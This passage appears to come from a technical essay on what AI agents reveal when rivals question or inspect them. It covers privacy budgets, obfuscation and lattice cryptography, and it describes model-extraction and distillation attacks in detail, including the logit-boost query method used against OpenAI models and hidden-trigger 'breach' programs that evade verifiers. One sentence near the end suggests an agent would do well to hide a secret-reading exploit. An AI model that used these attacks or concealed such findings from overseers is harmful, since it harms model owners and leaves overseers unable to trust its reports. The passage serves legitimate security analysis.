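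Two answers that are harmless separately can be damaging together. In the earlier example, a rival hoped to extract 30, lost 0.4 for each unit of harm it threatened, and thought any threshold from 0 to 200 equally likely. Suppose one answer tells it that the threshold is below 100, and another that the threshold is either between 0 and 50 or between 100 and 150. With either answer alone, the rival would gain at most 0.3x on average from a threat of size x and lose 0.4x by making it, so it makes no threats. Together, the answers put the threshold below 50, so the rival can threaten 50, losing 20 to gain 30.

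An answer reveals less if the rival could have predicted it. If a rival is already 99% sure that an agent keeps its agreements, the answer to that question gives it about 0.08 bits on average. Answers about whether an agent complies with a deal therefore tend to leak less than answers about its limits.

### Secrecy that protects everything but the answer

With a zero-knowledge proof, the agent can convince the rival that it would refuse a threat of 500 without revealing anything else about its code. This doesn't protect the agent if the answer is all the rival wanted. Joint computation and sealed inspectors have the same limitation. Proofs even help the rival a little, because they guarantee that all ten answers are true.

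In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues assumed similar secrecy when they attacked commercial models. They used the models' answers but no information from running times or other side effects, and still recovered part of the weights of two OpenAI models.

### What a refusal reveals

The agent could refuse questions that come too close to its secret, but the rival can then use the refusals to find it. Suppose the agent refuses any question within 50 steps of its threshold. If the threshold is 637, it answers questions about 586 and 688 and refuses everything in between. The rival can find both edges of the refused range with at most 17 questions and take the midpoint. If the rival knows the 50-step rule, it needs only one edge, which takes ten questions, as before.

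Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in a possible defence against their own attack. A developer could hide the size of a model's internal layers by limiting how many revealing queries a user can make about each prompt. But if the developer sets the limit just below the number needed to discover the size, anyone who learns the limit also learns the size.

An agent should use a rule that doesn't depend on its secret to decide which questions to refuse. For example, it could answer only questions on a list it published in advance. A rival may still treat a refusal as bad news if an agent with nothing to hide would have put that question on its list.

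### Rebuilding a hidden record

An agent can also answer questions with numbers, and making those numbers slightly wrong doesn't necessarily protect a secret. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* describes the main results, which Dinur and Nissim published in 2003. Suppose an agent secretly gives discounts to some of its n customers. A rival can ask how many customers in any group get a discount, and the agent answers each question with an error of at most E.

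The rival looks for any list of discounts that fits all the answers to within E. If m customers get a discount but are missing from the rival's list, the true count for that group is m and the list's count is 0. The agent's answer is within E of both, so m is at most 2E. The same argument covers customers listed by mistake, so the list contains at most 4E errors. With 1,000 customers and answers off by up to 10, the rival gets at least 960 customers right.

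This version needs an answer for every possible group, which is far too many. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that if the errors are small compared with √n, a rival can use linear programming to recover almost the whole list from a manageable number of random questions. These attacks reveal almost nothing until the rival has asked on the order of n questions, and then they reveal most of the list at once, so an owner that watches for gradual leaks might notice too late.

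These attacks also work in the real world. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* describes attacks on Diffix, a commercial system that answers statistical questions about private data. Its maker, Aircloak, had added defences against known attacks and paid outsiders to look for new ones, who found several weaknesses. According to the blog *Ted is writing things*, the US Census Bureau attacked some of its own 2010 data and succeeded far more often than it had expected. This convinced the bureau to use differential privacy for the 2020 census.

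### A privacy budget for 100 questions

Differential privacy adds random noise to answers and keeps account of how much they reveal together. In its usual form, it protects one person's record in a database. To protect an agent's threshold, it would require that for any two possible thresholds s and s′, and any answer y,

P(y | s) ≤ e^ε · P(y | s′).

The smaller ε is, the less an answer can help a rival tell two thresholds apart. If ε is 1, a rival that initially considered two thresholds equally likely can become at most 73% sure of either one.

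A simple way to meet this condition for a yes-or-no question is to give the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the false one otherwise. For a series of k answers, the basic composition rule adds up the losses:

ε_total = kε.

Each answer can multiply the odds between two thresholds by at most e^ε, so k answers can multiply them by at most e^(kε). *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows that no tighter bound is possible if the guarantee has to hold without exception.

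The worst case is very unlikely, however, because some of the noisy answers point the wrong way and partly cancel the others. Smith (2025), in *Advanced Composition*, proves a rule that uses this and allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability δ:

ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

When ε is small, the total grows roughly as the square root of the number of answers. The table shows the limits on an agent's answers if it wants a total of 1, with δ set at one in a million.

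| Questions | Composition rule | ε per answer | How often each answer is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None needed | 1 | 73.1% |
| 100 | Basic | 0.01 | 50.2% |
| 100 | Advanced | 0.0187 | 50.5% |

With 100 questions, the answers are hardly better than coin tosses. In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015) worked out exactly how fast privacy degrades over a series of answers, but even with their exact bound, each answer would be true less than 51% of the time.

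Noise is especially harmful when a deal depends on the verdict, because it obscures the fact that Alice needs to be sure of. Suppose she trusts Bobble's AI only if a noisy inspector passes it, and the inspector gives the true verdict with probability p. Bobble earns $25,000 × p on average if its AI cooperates and $150,000 × (1 − p) if it would defect. Cooperating earns Bobble more only if p is above 6/7, which requires an ε of at least 1.79. One such verdict uses more than the whole budget in the table, and it still rejects up to one in seven honest AIs.

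A rival can also reduce the effect of noise by repeating its questions. If each answer is true 90% of the time, with fresh noise each time, a rival that asks each of the ten threshold questions five times and takes the majority answer will find the exact threshold in about 92% of attempts. The agent could store its first answer to each question and repeat it, but the rival could then ask about a slightly different number, such as 501 instead of 500.

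Noise works much better for statistics about many separate events. An agent might report how many of its million deliveries were late, along with 99 similar counts. Under basic composition with a total ε of 1, each count needs noise of about 141. That barely changes a count in the thousands, but it hides whether any particular delivery was late. It doesn't hide a policy that affects all the deliveries, because that shows up in the totals.

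### Recovering models from their answers

A rival with enough answers can sometimes recover the model itself. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models that they had trained on commercial services run by Amazon and BigML. Some of these were logistic regressions, which turn d input numbers x into a probability p using d weights w and a constant β. The formula can be rearranged as

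ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β.

Each answer gives one linear equation, so d + 1 answers are enough to solve for every weight. Tramèr and colleagues copied one Amazon model exactly with 650 queries in 70 seconds. They needed 4,013 queries to copy a BigML decision tree exactly, which would have cost at most about $20 at the prices they list. When they used only the predicted category, not the probability, they still matched more than 99% of the answers but needed up to 100 times more queries.

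Neural networks are harder to recover. Many simple ones use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. As an attacker moves the network's input along a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off, and then the rate changes. Each point where the rate changes provides an equation about that neuron's weights. By 2020, researchers could use these equations to recover small networks from their raw numerical outputs.

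If the network gives only a label, such as "dog" or "car", the attacker can't see the rate of change. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs only labels. The attacker uses the halving search from the threshold example to find a point where the label flips, then follows the border between the two labels until the border bends, which happens where a neuron switches. The paper, presented at a 2025 cryptography conference, reports recovering 935,370 parameters of an image classifier this way.

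However, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that the tests on trained networks in that earlier work took some internal values directly from the network. Ito and colleagues were the first to recover trained deep networks using only labels. Their four networks had only 16 neurons in each hidden layer. The copies gave the same labels as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of random inputs, but copying each of the smaller networks took about 5.3 billion queries. At $0.50 per 1,000 queries, Google's minimum price in 2016, that would cost about $2.7 million for a network with fewer than 14,000 parameters.

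Carlini, Paleka and colleagues attacked much larger models but recovered only the last layer. A language model's last layer turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for each word in its vocabulary, which has far more than h words. The lists of scores can differ in only h independent ways, however varied the prompts are. After slightly more than h prompts, each new list is a combination of earlier ones, so the attacker can work out h. The same data reveals the layer's weights, apart from a change of coordinates that the attacker can't determine.

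The services showed only the few most likely words, but they let users raise or lower the scores of chosen words. An attacker could therefore uncover a hidden word's score by raising it until the word appeared among those shown. Even without seeing any probabilities, an attacker could work out the score by searching for the smallest boost that made the word the model's first choice. This search took about ten queries per score, and a better version took 3.7.

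| Target | What the attacker saw | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon logistic regression, 2016 | Probabilities | 650 | Exact copy |
| BigML decision tree, 2016 | Category and confidence | 4,013 | Exact copy |
| OpenAI's ada, 2024 | Top word probabilities | Under 20 million ($4) | Last layer |
| OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, 2024 | Top word probabilities | Under 40 million ($200) | Size of internal layers |
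| Four-layer networks, 2026 | Labels only | 5.3 billion | At least 98.5% agreement |
| Six-layer networks, 2026 | Labels only | 106 billion | At least 99.7% agreement |

The attack on OpenAI's models took many queries but cost little because each query was tiny. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer. The exact methods for small networks don't transfer to language models, partly because a language model's input is words, which an attacker can't change by tiny amounts.

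Exact recovery advanced quickly in 2026 but still applied only to small, simple networks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the label-only attack by several orders of magnitude and extends it to a small image network of a different type. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, showed that an attacker who sees raw outputs doesn't need to know the number or size of the layers. The attacker can guess a layer's size, start the recovery and detect a wrong guess from the results, so keeping the architecture secret is weak protection.

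An earlier paper by Ito and colleagues, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), shows that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the label-only attack. The attacker has to find an input that switches the neuron off, which gets exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

### Copying what a model does

A rival can acquire an agent's abilities without its exact weights by training its own model on the agent's answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Many of the requests looked harmless individually, but Anthropic recognised the campaigns by the number of similar requests across coordinated accounts.

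By September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI had named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. That month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described operators who got the company's models to reproduce hidden reasoning without breaking into any system.

A rival can probably copy an agent better if the agent explains its verdicts than if it only states them. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, Anthropic found that a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries.

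In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. These defences include restrictions on access to the model's reasoning, software that detects attempts to extract it, and tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying. According to the same report, Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away.

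### Limiting what a series reveals

The simplest defence is to limit the number of questions in advance. With three yes-or-no answers, a rival can't be sure of narrowing 1,000 possible thresholds to fewer than 125. The limit has to last as long as the secret does, and it should count ordinary dealings as well. A buyer can find a seller's lowest price without consulting an inspector by making ten real offers and noting which are accepted, although it may have to honour those. A limit also requires the owner to control who gets answers, which it can't do if a rival has an obfuscated program to run as often as it likes.

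Agreeing on all the questions in advance can help more than a low limit on their number. The rival in the threshold example chose each question after hearing the last answer. If it had to submit all ten threat sizes in advance, the answers would only place the threshold in one of 11 parts of the scale, each about 91 steps long if the sizes were evenly spaced. But this protection fails if the rival can ask for each digit of the threshold written as a ten-digit binary number, because even a fixed list would then reveal the exact threshold. Each side should therefore be able to reject questions that the deal doesn't need.

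The two sides can also replace many verdicts with one. If a deal has ten conditions, the inspector can report only whether the agent meets all of them. This combined verdict has two possible values, compared with 1,024 possible patterns for ten separate verdicts. If the agent fails, the rival doesn't learn which condition it failed. If it passes, the rival still learns that all ten conditions hold, so the list should include only conditions the deal needs. The rival must also not be able to ask again with one condition removed, because a changed answer would show that the agent failed that condition.

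Deliberately false answers are a poor defence between agents that need to trust each other. The US agencies recommend that AI companies subtly alter their responses to anyone they suspect of distilling their models. This may suit a company that wants the copying to fail. But an agent that alters its verdicts undermines the reason for giving them, and it can't attach valid proofs to false verdicts.

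Finally, an agent can change its policy between rounds. If it draws a new threshold at random after each deal, old answers become useless. Small changes help much less. If the threshold moves by at most ten steps, a rival that knew the old one has only 21 possibilities left and needs at most five more questions. The agent also can't change the parts that carry out its promises unless the other side verifies them again. A persistent rival may also start over. When Anthropic released a new model during one of the distillation campaigns, the company running the campaign redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

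### When rivals pool their answers

Limiting how many questions each rival can ask does little if rivals share the answers. Ten rivals with one question each can find the threshold as easily as one rival with ten, as long as each hears the earlier answers before it asks. One rival can also pose as many different ones by using multiple accounts. Anthropic found a single network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

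If five rivals each get a freshly randomised answer to the same question, they can pool them and take the majority to reduce the noise, just as one rival could by asking five times. Composition rules apply to all the answers about a secret, whoever receives them, so an agent needs a single privacy budget for all its rivals.

The first few rivals can use up a shared budget, leaving later partners with no proof that the agent is trustworthy. A hostile rival might do this to block the agent's other deals. Enforcing the budget also means keeping a common record of everyone's questions, which Carlini and colleagues warn could harm users' privacy.

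The agent can avoid much of this leakage by giving everyone the same answers. It could publish a short list of verdicts, with proofs, that covers what most partners need to know. Rivals then gain nothing by comparing answers, and the total leak doesn't grow as more of them ask. Partners with unusual requirements would still need extra answers, which the agent should assume will reach all its rivals. If several agents run on the same weights, they need to share one list and one limit on how much they reveal, because an answer from any of them may reveal something about the rest.

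## Obfuscated programs that run but cannot be read

Program obfuscation would rewrite an agent's code so that anyone could run it but nobody could work out how it works. The agent could then give the code to a rival without revealing its workings, instead of withholding it and answering the rival's questions through an inspector. Jain, Lin and Sahai write in *Indistinguishability obfuscation* that cryptographers have wanted such a "one-way compiler" since at least 1976.

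### The ideal, and a program that defeats it

Ideally, the obfuscated program would be a "virtual black box". Whatever a rival could work out by studying its text, the rival could also have worked out by sending the original program inputs and looking at the outputs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first presented in 2001, state this precisely. For every efficient attacker A that reads the obfuscated program O(P), there must be an efficient attacker S that can only run P and does almost as well:

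|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| ≤ ε.

Here ε shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the program gets longer. The definition requires very little, because each attacker outputs a single bit. Barak and colleagues prove that no obfuscator can meet even this definition for all programs.

The argument uses two programs. The first is a vault with a secret 128-bit password and a secret 128-bit reply. It returns the reply when given the password, and zeros otherwise. The second is a checker that takes another program as input and runs it on the vault's password. The checker outputs 1 if that program returns the secret reply, and 0 if not.

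A rival with only black-box access to both programs will almost certainly see nothing but zeros, because each guess at the password or the reply has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right. The rival therefore can't tell the vault from a program that always returns zeros. But a rival that holds the obfuscated text of both programs can run the checker on the vault. The checker outputs 1, so the rival knows the vault is real. The two programs can be combined into one, with a switch that selects between them, so the proof covers single programs too.

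An obfuscated program still runs, so a rival can give its text to another program as input, however well that text is scrambled. Barak and colleagues extend the idea to programs whose entire source code anyone can reconstruct from any program that behaves the same way, even though black-box access reveals almost nothing about that code. They acknowledge that the example is somewhat contrived, but designers of agents for program games can't dismiss it, because those agents read other programs, as the checker does.

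### What indistinguishability obfuscation hides

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which their proof doesn't rule out. It requires that if two programs have the same size and always give the same output for the same input, nobody with realistic computing power can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

Suppose a seller's program accepts any offer of at least 80. One version calculates the 80 by adding a margin of 20 to a cost of 60, and another stores the number 80. If the seller pads them to the same size, iO makes their obfuscated versions look alike. A rival that receives the obfuscated first version therefore can't find the 60, because the second version doesn't contain it. In general, iO hides a secret if some equivalent program of the same size doesn't contain that secret.

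iO doesn't hide anything that shows in the program's behaviour. The rival can find the 80 with a few well-chosen offers. Nor does iO guarantee that a neural network's weights stay hidden, since every program that behaves like the network might reveal them. For the unusual programs that Barak and colleagues constructed, iO hides nothing of value.

For years, proposals for indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) relied on heuristics or newly invented assumptions. In 2021, Jain and colleagues showed how to build it from four well-studied assumptions. This settled the main theoretical question for security against ordinary computers, but a large quantum computer could break one of the four.

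### What a rival can still do with the program

The table compares what a rival can do with an agent's readable weights and with a well-obfuscated copy.

| Use | Readable weights | Obfuscated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the agent's reply to any message | Yes | Yes |
| Test offers, threats and odd inputs in private | Yes | Yes |
| Calculate gradients to guide the search for flaws | Directly | Only by estimating them from many runs |
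| Read internal states | Yes | No |
| Retrain the agent | Yes | No, but it can train an imitation |
| Use the agent for its own purposes | Yes | Yes |

Obfuscation therefore protects an agent mainly against gradient-based attacks and rivals that want to modify it. In the experiments described earlier, attackers with access to the weights usually had a moderate advantage over those who could only run the model, and obfuscation would remove only that advantage. A rival could find the agent's threshold for giving in to threats just as easily as before, because it can run the halving search on its own copy, where the owner cannot see or limit the questions.

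An obfuscated program can't count how many times a rival has run it, because the rival can always start again with a fresh copy. *MachinaIO*, Sora and Enrico's proposal to build practical obfuscation, suggests that the Ethereum blockchain could keep this record instead. An agent could then give its rival a program that answers a question only if the rival supplies a ticket for that exact question, signed by the blockchain. The blockchain could stop issuing tickets after ten.

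If an obfuscated agent generates its passwords from a seed hidden in its code, the rival can run the copy on the same inputs and get the same passwords. As with readable code, the real agent has to make its random choices afresh after disclosure.

Trust sometimes requires only the ability to run the copy. In the trust game, Alice's programmer only has to see what Bobble's AI will do, and running an obfuscated copy shows that as well as running a readable one. CliqueBot can also compare obfuscated texts if both sides submit the same one. But DupocBot would probably defect against an obfuscated opponent because it would find no proof that the opponent will cooperate.

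### Proving a property before hiding the code

Obfuscation also makes it harder for a verifier to find hidden behavior. The vault program is a simple model of an agent with a hidden breach, since it behaves harmlessly on every input except one. If the breach has a 128-bit trigger and the obfuscation is ideal, a verifier can find it only by guessing. Inspectors of ordinary written programs would lose their best tool, reading the code, while auditors of neural networks would lose relatively little because reading the internal states has helped them only modestly so far.

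The revealer can repair this by proving what the program does before hiding it:

1. It makes a cryptographic commitment to the readable program.
2. It gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program has the agreed property, such as delivering the goods at any price of $800 or more.
3. It obfuscates the program, using secret random numbers, and hands over the result.
4. It gives a second zero-knowledge proof that the agreed obfuscator, run on the committed program, produces exactly this result.

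Obfuscation doesn't change what a program does, so the inspector's version has the same property. Without the last step, the revealer could prove the property for an honest program and then give the inspector an obfuscated dishonest one.

Some obfuscators preserve a program's behaviour only with high probability, so a dishonest revealer could also search for random numbers that produce a faulty copy. To prevent this, the inspector can contribute random numbers, which the revealer must combine with numbers it has already committed to. The inspector must not learn the combined numbers, because they could help it undo the obfuscation.

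The second proof would need a lot of computation, since it covers every step of the obfuscation. For simple promises, leaving part of the program readable takes less computation. The revealer could obfuscate only the code that sets prices and put it inside a short public program that delivers the goods whenever a buyer pays $800. The inspector can read the outer program and confirm that the obfuscated code cannot override it.

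Formal proofs also matter to obfuscation itself when an agent accepts messages of any length. In *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) study obfuscation for such programs. It guarantees that the obfuscated versions of two programs will look alike if the programs' equivalence has a proof in a particular logical system. A revealer that wants this guarantee should therefore write its program so that the equivalence is easy to prove.

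### Six hours for four bits

Obfuscation with a security proof is far from practical for agents. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter from the Zero Knowledge podcast, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50 GB file. A 4-bit circuit has only 16 possible inputs, so anyone with the file can try them all and record the outputs. A table of those 16 outputs would do the same job and hide the circuit's workings just as well.

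The newsletter describes the work of Machina iO, a team in the Ethereum Foundation's PSE research group. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, lists limitations of the team's implementation in July 2025. The implementation hid a single key rather than a whole circuit, left out the step that turns a more limited kind of obfuscation into full iO, and used settings that might have been too optimistic to be secure.

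In the team's method, the obfuscator publishes two matrices for each input bit, one for 0 and one for 1. To run the program on the input 101, the user multiplies a published starting vector by the first bit's matrix for 1, then the second bit's matrix for 0, then the third bit's matrix for 1. This produces an encoding tied to that input, from which the user can decrypt the answer. A program with 64 input bits needs 128 matrices to cover all 2⁶⁴ inputs.

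Suegami, Bottazzi and Park present the theory behind this method in *Diamond iO* (2025). The older approach ran a complicated encryption procedure inside itself for every input bit. In the paper's June 2026 revision, they estimate that using matrix products instead makes this part of the work at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. They still describe iO as far from practical, because decrypting the answer now takes nearly all the time. By their estimate, the matrix products account for less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the total. If the matrix products took one nanosecond, the whole evaluation would take more than 10²⁴ seconds, or about 30 million billion years. The 4-bit demonstration was presumably feasible because it left out most of this work.

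In its *Machina iO* roadmap, PSE aimed to obfuscate a program with at least 64 input bits in the third quarter of 2026. Sixty-four bits hold only eight letters of ordinary text. In May, the roadmap was marked 10% complete. Another version from PSE allowed the team to present "its concrete estimation" instead of a working demonstration. By late August, PSE's latest listed post on obfuscation was from May and concerned decryption keys, so there was no sign that the team had met the target.

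The longer-term plan is to obfuscate only a very small part of the agent. The rival would run the rest under homomorphic encryption and get an encrypted answer. It would then give that answer to a small obfuscated program, along with a proof that it had done the calculation correctly. The program would check the proof before decrypting the answer. Without this check, the rival could have the program decrypt the agent itself. Sora and Enrico note that suitable proofs are longer than 10 kilobytes, over a thousand times the 64-bit input target. They also acknowledge that their security proof requires some parameters to grow on the order of 2^L for L input bits, a problem they have set aside for now.

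Secure hardware avoids much of this difficulty. *HOP* (Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues, 2017) uses it to get around the proof that software alone can't achieve ideal obfuscation. *HardCODE* (Saha, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a form of iO with little slowdown, using a secret key in a tamper-proof device. But its test circuit has only six logic gates, and anyone who extracts the key from the device defeats the scheme. Attackers have extracted keys from the chips used for sealed inspectors.

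### Disguises in everyday use

Developers who put language models on phones and laptops use disguises that need much less computation. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines designs in which a sealed part of the device does the light work and an ordinary graphics chip does the heavy matrix multiplications. The sealed part disguises the weights with a mask before sending them out, then corrects the results that come back. A completely random mask would be secure, but removing its effect would take as much computation as the original multiplication, so designers use simpler masks.

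Zhou and colleagues show that seven published designs all disguise a weight matrix W with some combination of four masks:

W̃ = (W + S + L) · D · Π.

S changes a small fraction of the entries, L adds a simple repeating pattern, D rescales each column, and Π shuffles the columns. Even together, these changes leave the direction of each column mostly visible. Doubling the column (3, 4) gives (6, 8), which points the same way, and shuffling only changes the column's position. If the model was adapted from a public one, an attacker can match each disguised column to the public column that points in the most similar direction.

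The pattern L hides more, but only in a few directions. In BERT-Base, one of the models tested, a column has 768 numbers and therefore 768 independent directions, and a typical pattern disturbs only two of them. Some designs replace their masks every few rounds to keep attackers from accumulating information, but this gives the attacker several different views of the same weights, and four views are enough to remove L. The attacker then fine-tunes the recovered model, usually on less than 1% as much data as the original training used.

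The attack produced accurate copies of models protected by the earlier designs. Zhou and colleagues also propose stronger masks that mix the rows and columns. On average, these reduced the copies' accuracy to about what an attacker could achieve by querying the model. But the researchers tested them only against the same attack, without adapting it to the new masks, and only on models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. The defence by Tan and colleagues described earlier secretly rearranges and rescales a base model's weights. It resembles two of the broken masks, so it may fail in a similar way once a rival has the protected weights.

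Ordinary software is also becoming easier to read. A company that sells a video game normally ships only the compiled program, which lacks the comments and most of the names that make source code readable. AI agents can help rebuild readable source code from the compiled program, a task that suits them because they can automatically check the rebuilt program against the original. A rival could check its reconstruction of a compiled agent in the same way. Scrambled names and compilation may slow down a weak reader, but a revealer should expect a strong one to recover readable source code.

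### What the schemes assume

Cryptographic obfuscation is secure only if certain mathematical problems are hard. The most widely used in this field is learning with errors, or LWE. Suppose the secret is x = 2 and y = 4, and all arithmetic is modulo 23. The equations 3x + 5y = 3 and 7x + 2y = 22 are enough to find it. But if each result is off by one, giving 3x + 5y = 4 and 7x + 2y = 21, the solution becomes x = 20 and y = 21. With only two unknowns, an attacker can try every small error. With hundreds, nobody knows a fast method, even for quantum computers. The problem is equivalent to one about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

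Nobody has built full iO from LWE alone. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) report that all current lattice-based candidates rely on new assumptions and that researchers have broken many of these. Diamond iO, for example, needs evasive LWE and an assumption its own team introduced, in addition to LWE. Evasive LWE has already failed in some settings, though Suegami argues that changes to the design prevent the known attacks. Branco and colleagues show that LWE would be enough for full iO if someone could first obfuscate a much narrower class of programs, those whose outputs look random.

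Designers often save space and time by using structured lattices, in which the coefficients follow a pattern. Each new equation can reuse the previous one's coefficients, shifted by one place, so 256 numbers do the work of 65,536. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, its running time on the affected lattices grows roughly as

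n^(log n),

where n is the size of each structured block. This is far slower growth than cryptographers had expected. The other results published with it support the security of unstructured lattices, and Anthropic found no better attack on those.

The algorithm doesn't threaten current encryption. CIRG estimates that breaking even the weakest versions of the new US standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the standards use blocks of 256 to 1,024, much smaller than the sizes at which the attack gains an advantage. He recommends that people who already use the standards do nothing for now. CIRG expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether the improvements will reach practical systems.

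Quantum attacks may threaten obfuscation more than ordinary encryption. Obfuscation's security proofs often require that attacks take at least 2^(n^c) steps for some c above zero, and an attack that takes n^(log n) steps is faster than this for any such c when n is large. A proof that relies on one of the affected structured problems therefore no longer guarantees security against quantum computers. Sora and Enrico built their first toy version on structured lattices, and switching to unstructured ones would make an already impractical system slower. Dujmovic and colleagues are trying to weaken the requirement and have removed it from one step of the construction for programs that accept inputs of any length.

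Not every theoretical breakthrough helps an attacker. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. CIRG notes that this led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices. But Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is no better than trying every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer.

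AI has also weakened a cryptographic scheme at realistic sizes. Anthropic reports that in 60 hours its Claude Mythos model effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. If a key strength of 128 bits falls to 64, an attack needs 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. Anthropic published its findings, but an agent that found a way to read its rivals' secrets would have good reason not to disclose it.

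### What a later break would expose

A rival can store what it receives today and wait for a better attack. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that officials already worry about this, because some data could still do damage if decrypted ten years from now. How much a later attack would reveal depends on what the rival was able to keep.

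| Device | What the rival can keep | What a later break exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment made with random powers | The commitment | Nothing |
| Schnorr proof | The published power | The secret exponent |
| Secret sharing, with random numbers from a trusted dealer | Its own shares | Nothing beyond the agreed result |
| Garbled circuit | The locked entries and some keys | The other side's input |
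| Homomorphic encryption | The encrypted input | The whole input |
| Sealed inspector | Recorded network traffic | The code sent to the inspector |
| Obfuscated program | The program | Possibly all the source code or weights |
| Answers with random noise | The answers | Nothing more |

Obfuscation carries the greatest risk because the rival holds a copy of the whole agent and gains white-box access to it if the obfuscation fails. With a sealed inspector, the two sides can avoid this risk by delivering their code on physical disks rather than over a network, as long as the inspector erases the code.

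Only forms of hiding that don't depend on a computationally hard problem work against a rival with unlimited computing power. Such a rival still can't recover code it never received, an unrecorded random draw, or a secret number when it holds only one of its two random shares. Adding random noise to an answer also gives lasting protection.

CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break both. A revealer could do this with iO by obfuscating a program with one scheme and then obfuscating the result with another. The final program would be secure as long as either scheme was, but the second scheme would have to process the enormous output of the first. Replacing secrets before a break is likely is more practical. If an agent adopts a new pricing policy every month, a rival gains little by reading the old one ten years later.

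A break can also let a revealer cheat, but only if it happens before the deal is complete. For example, a commitment made with random powers hides its bit permanently but doesn't bind a revealer that already has a quantum computer. No commitment can be both hiding and binding against unlimited computing power. If a deal lasts a year but the secret matters for decades, the revealer should choose a commitment that hides the secret permanently, since the inspector needs it to stay binding only until the deal is done.
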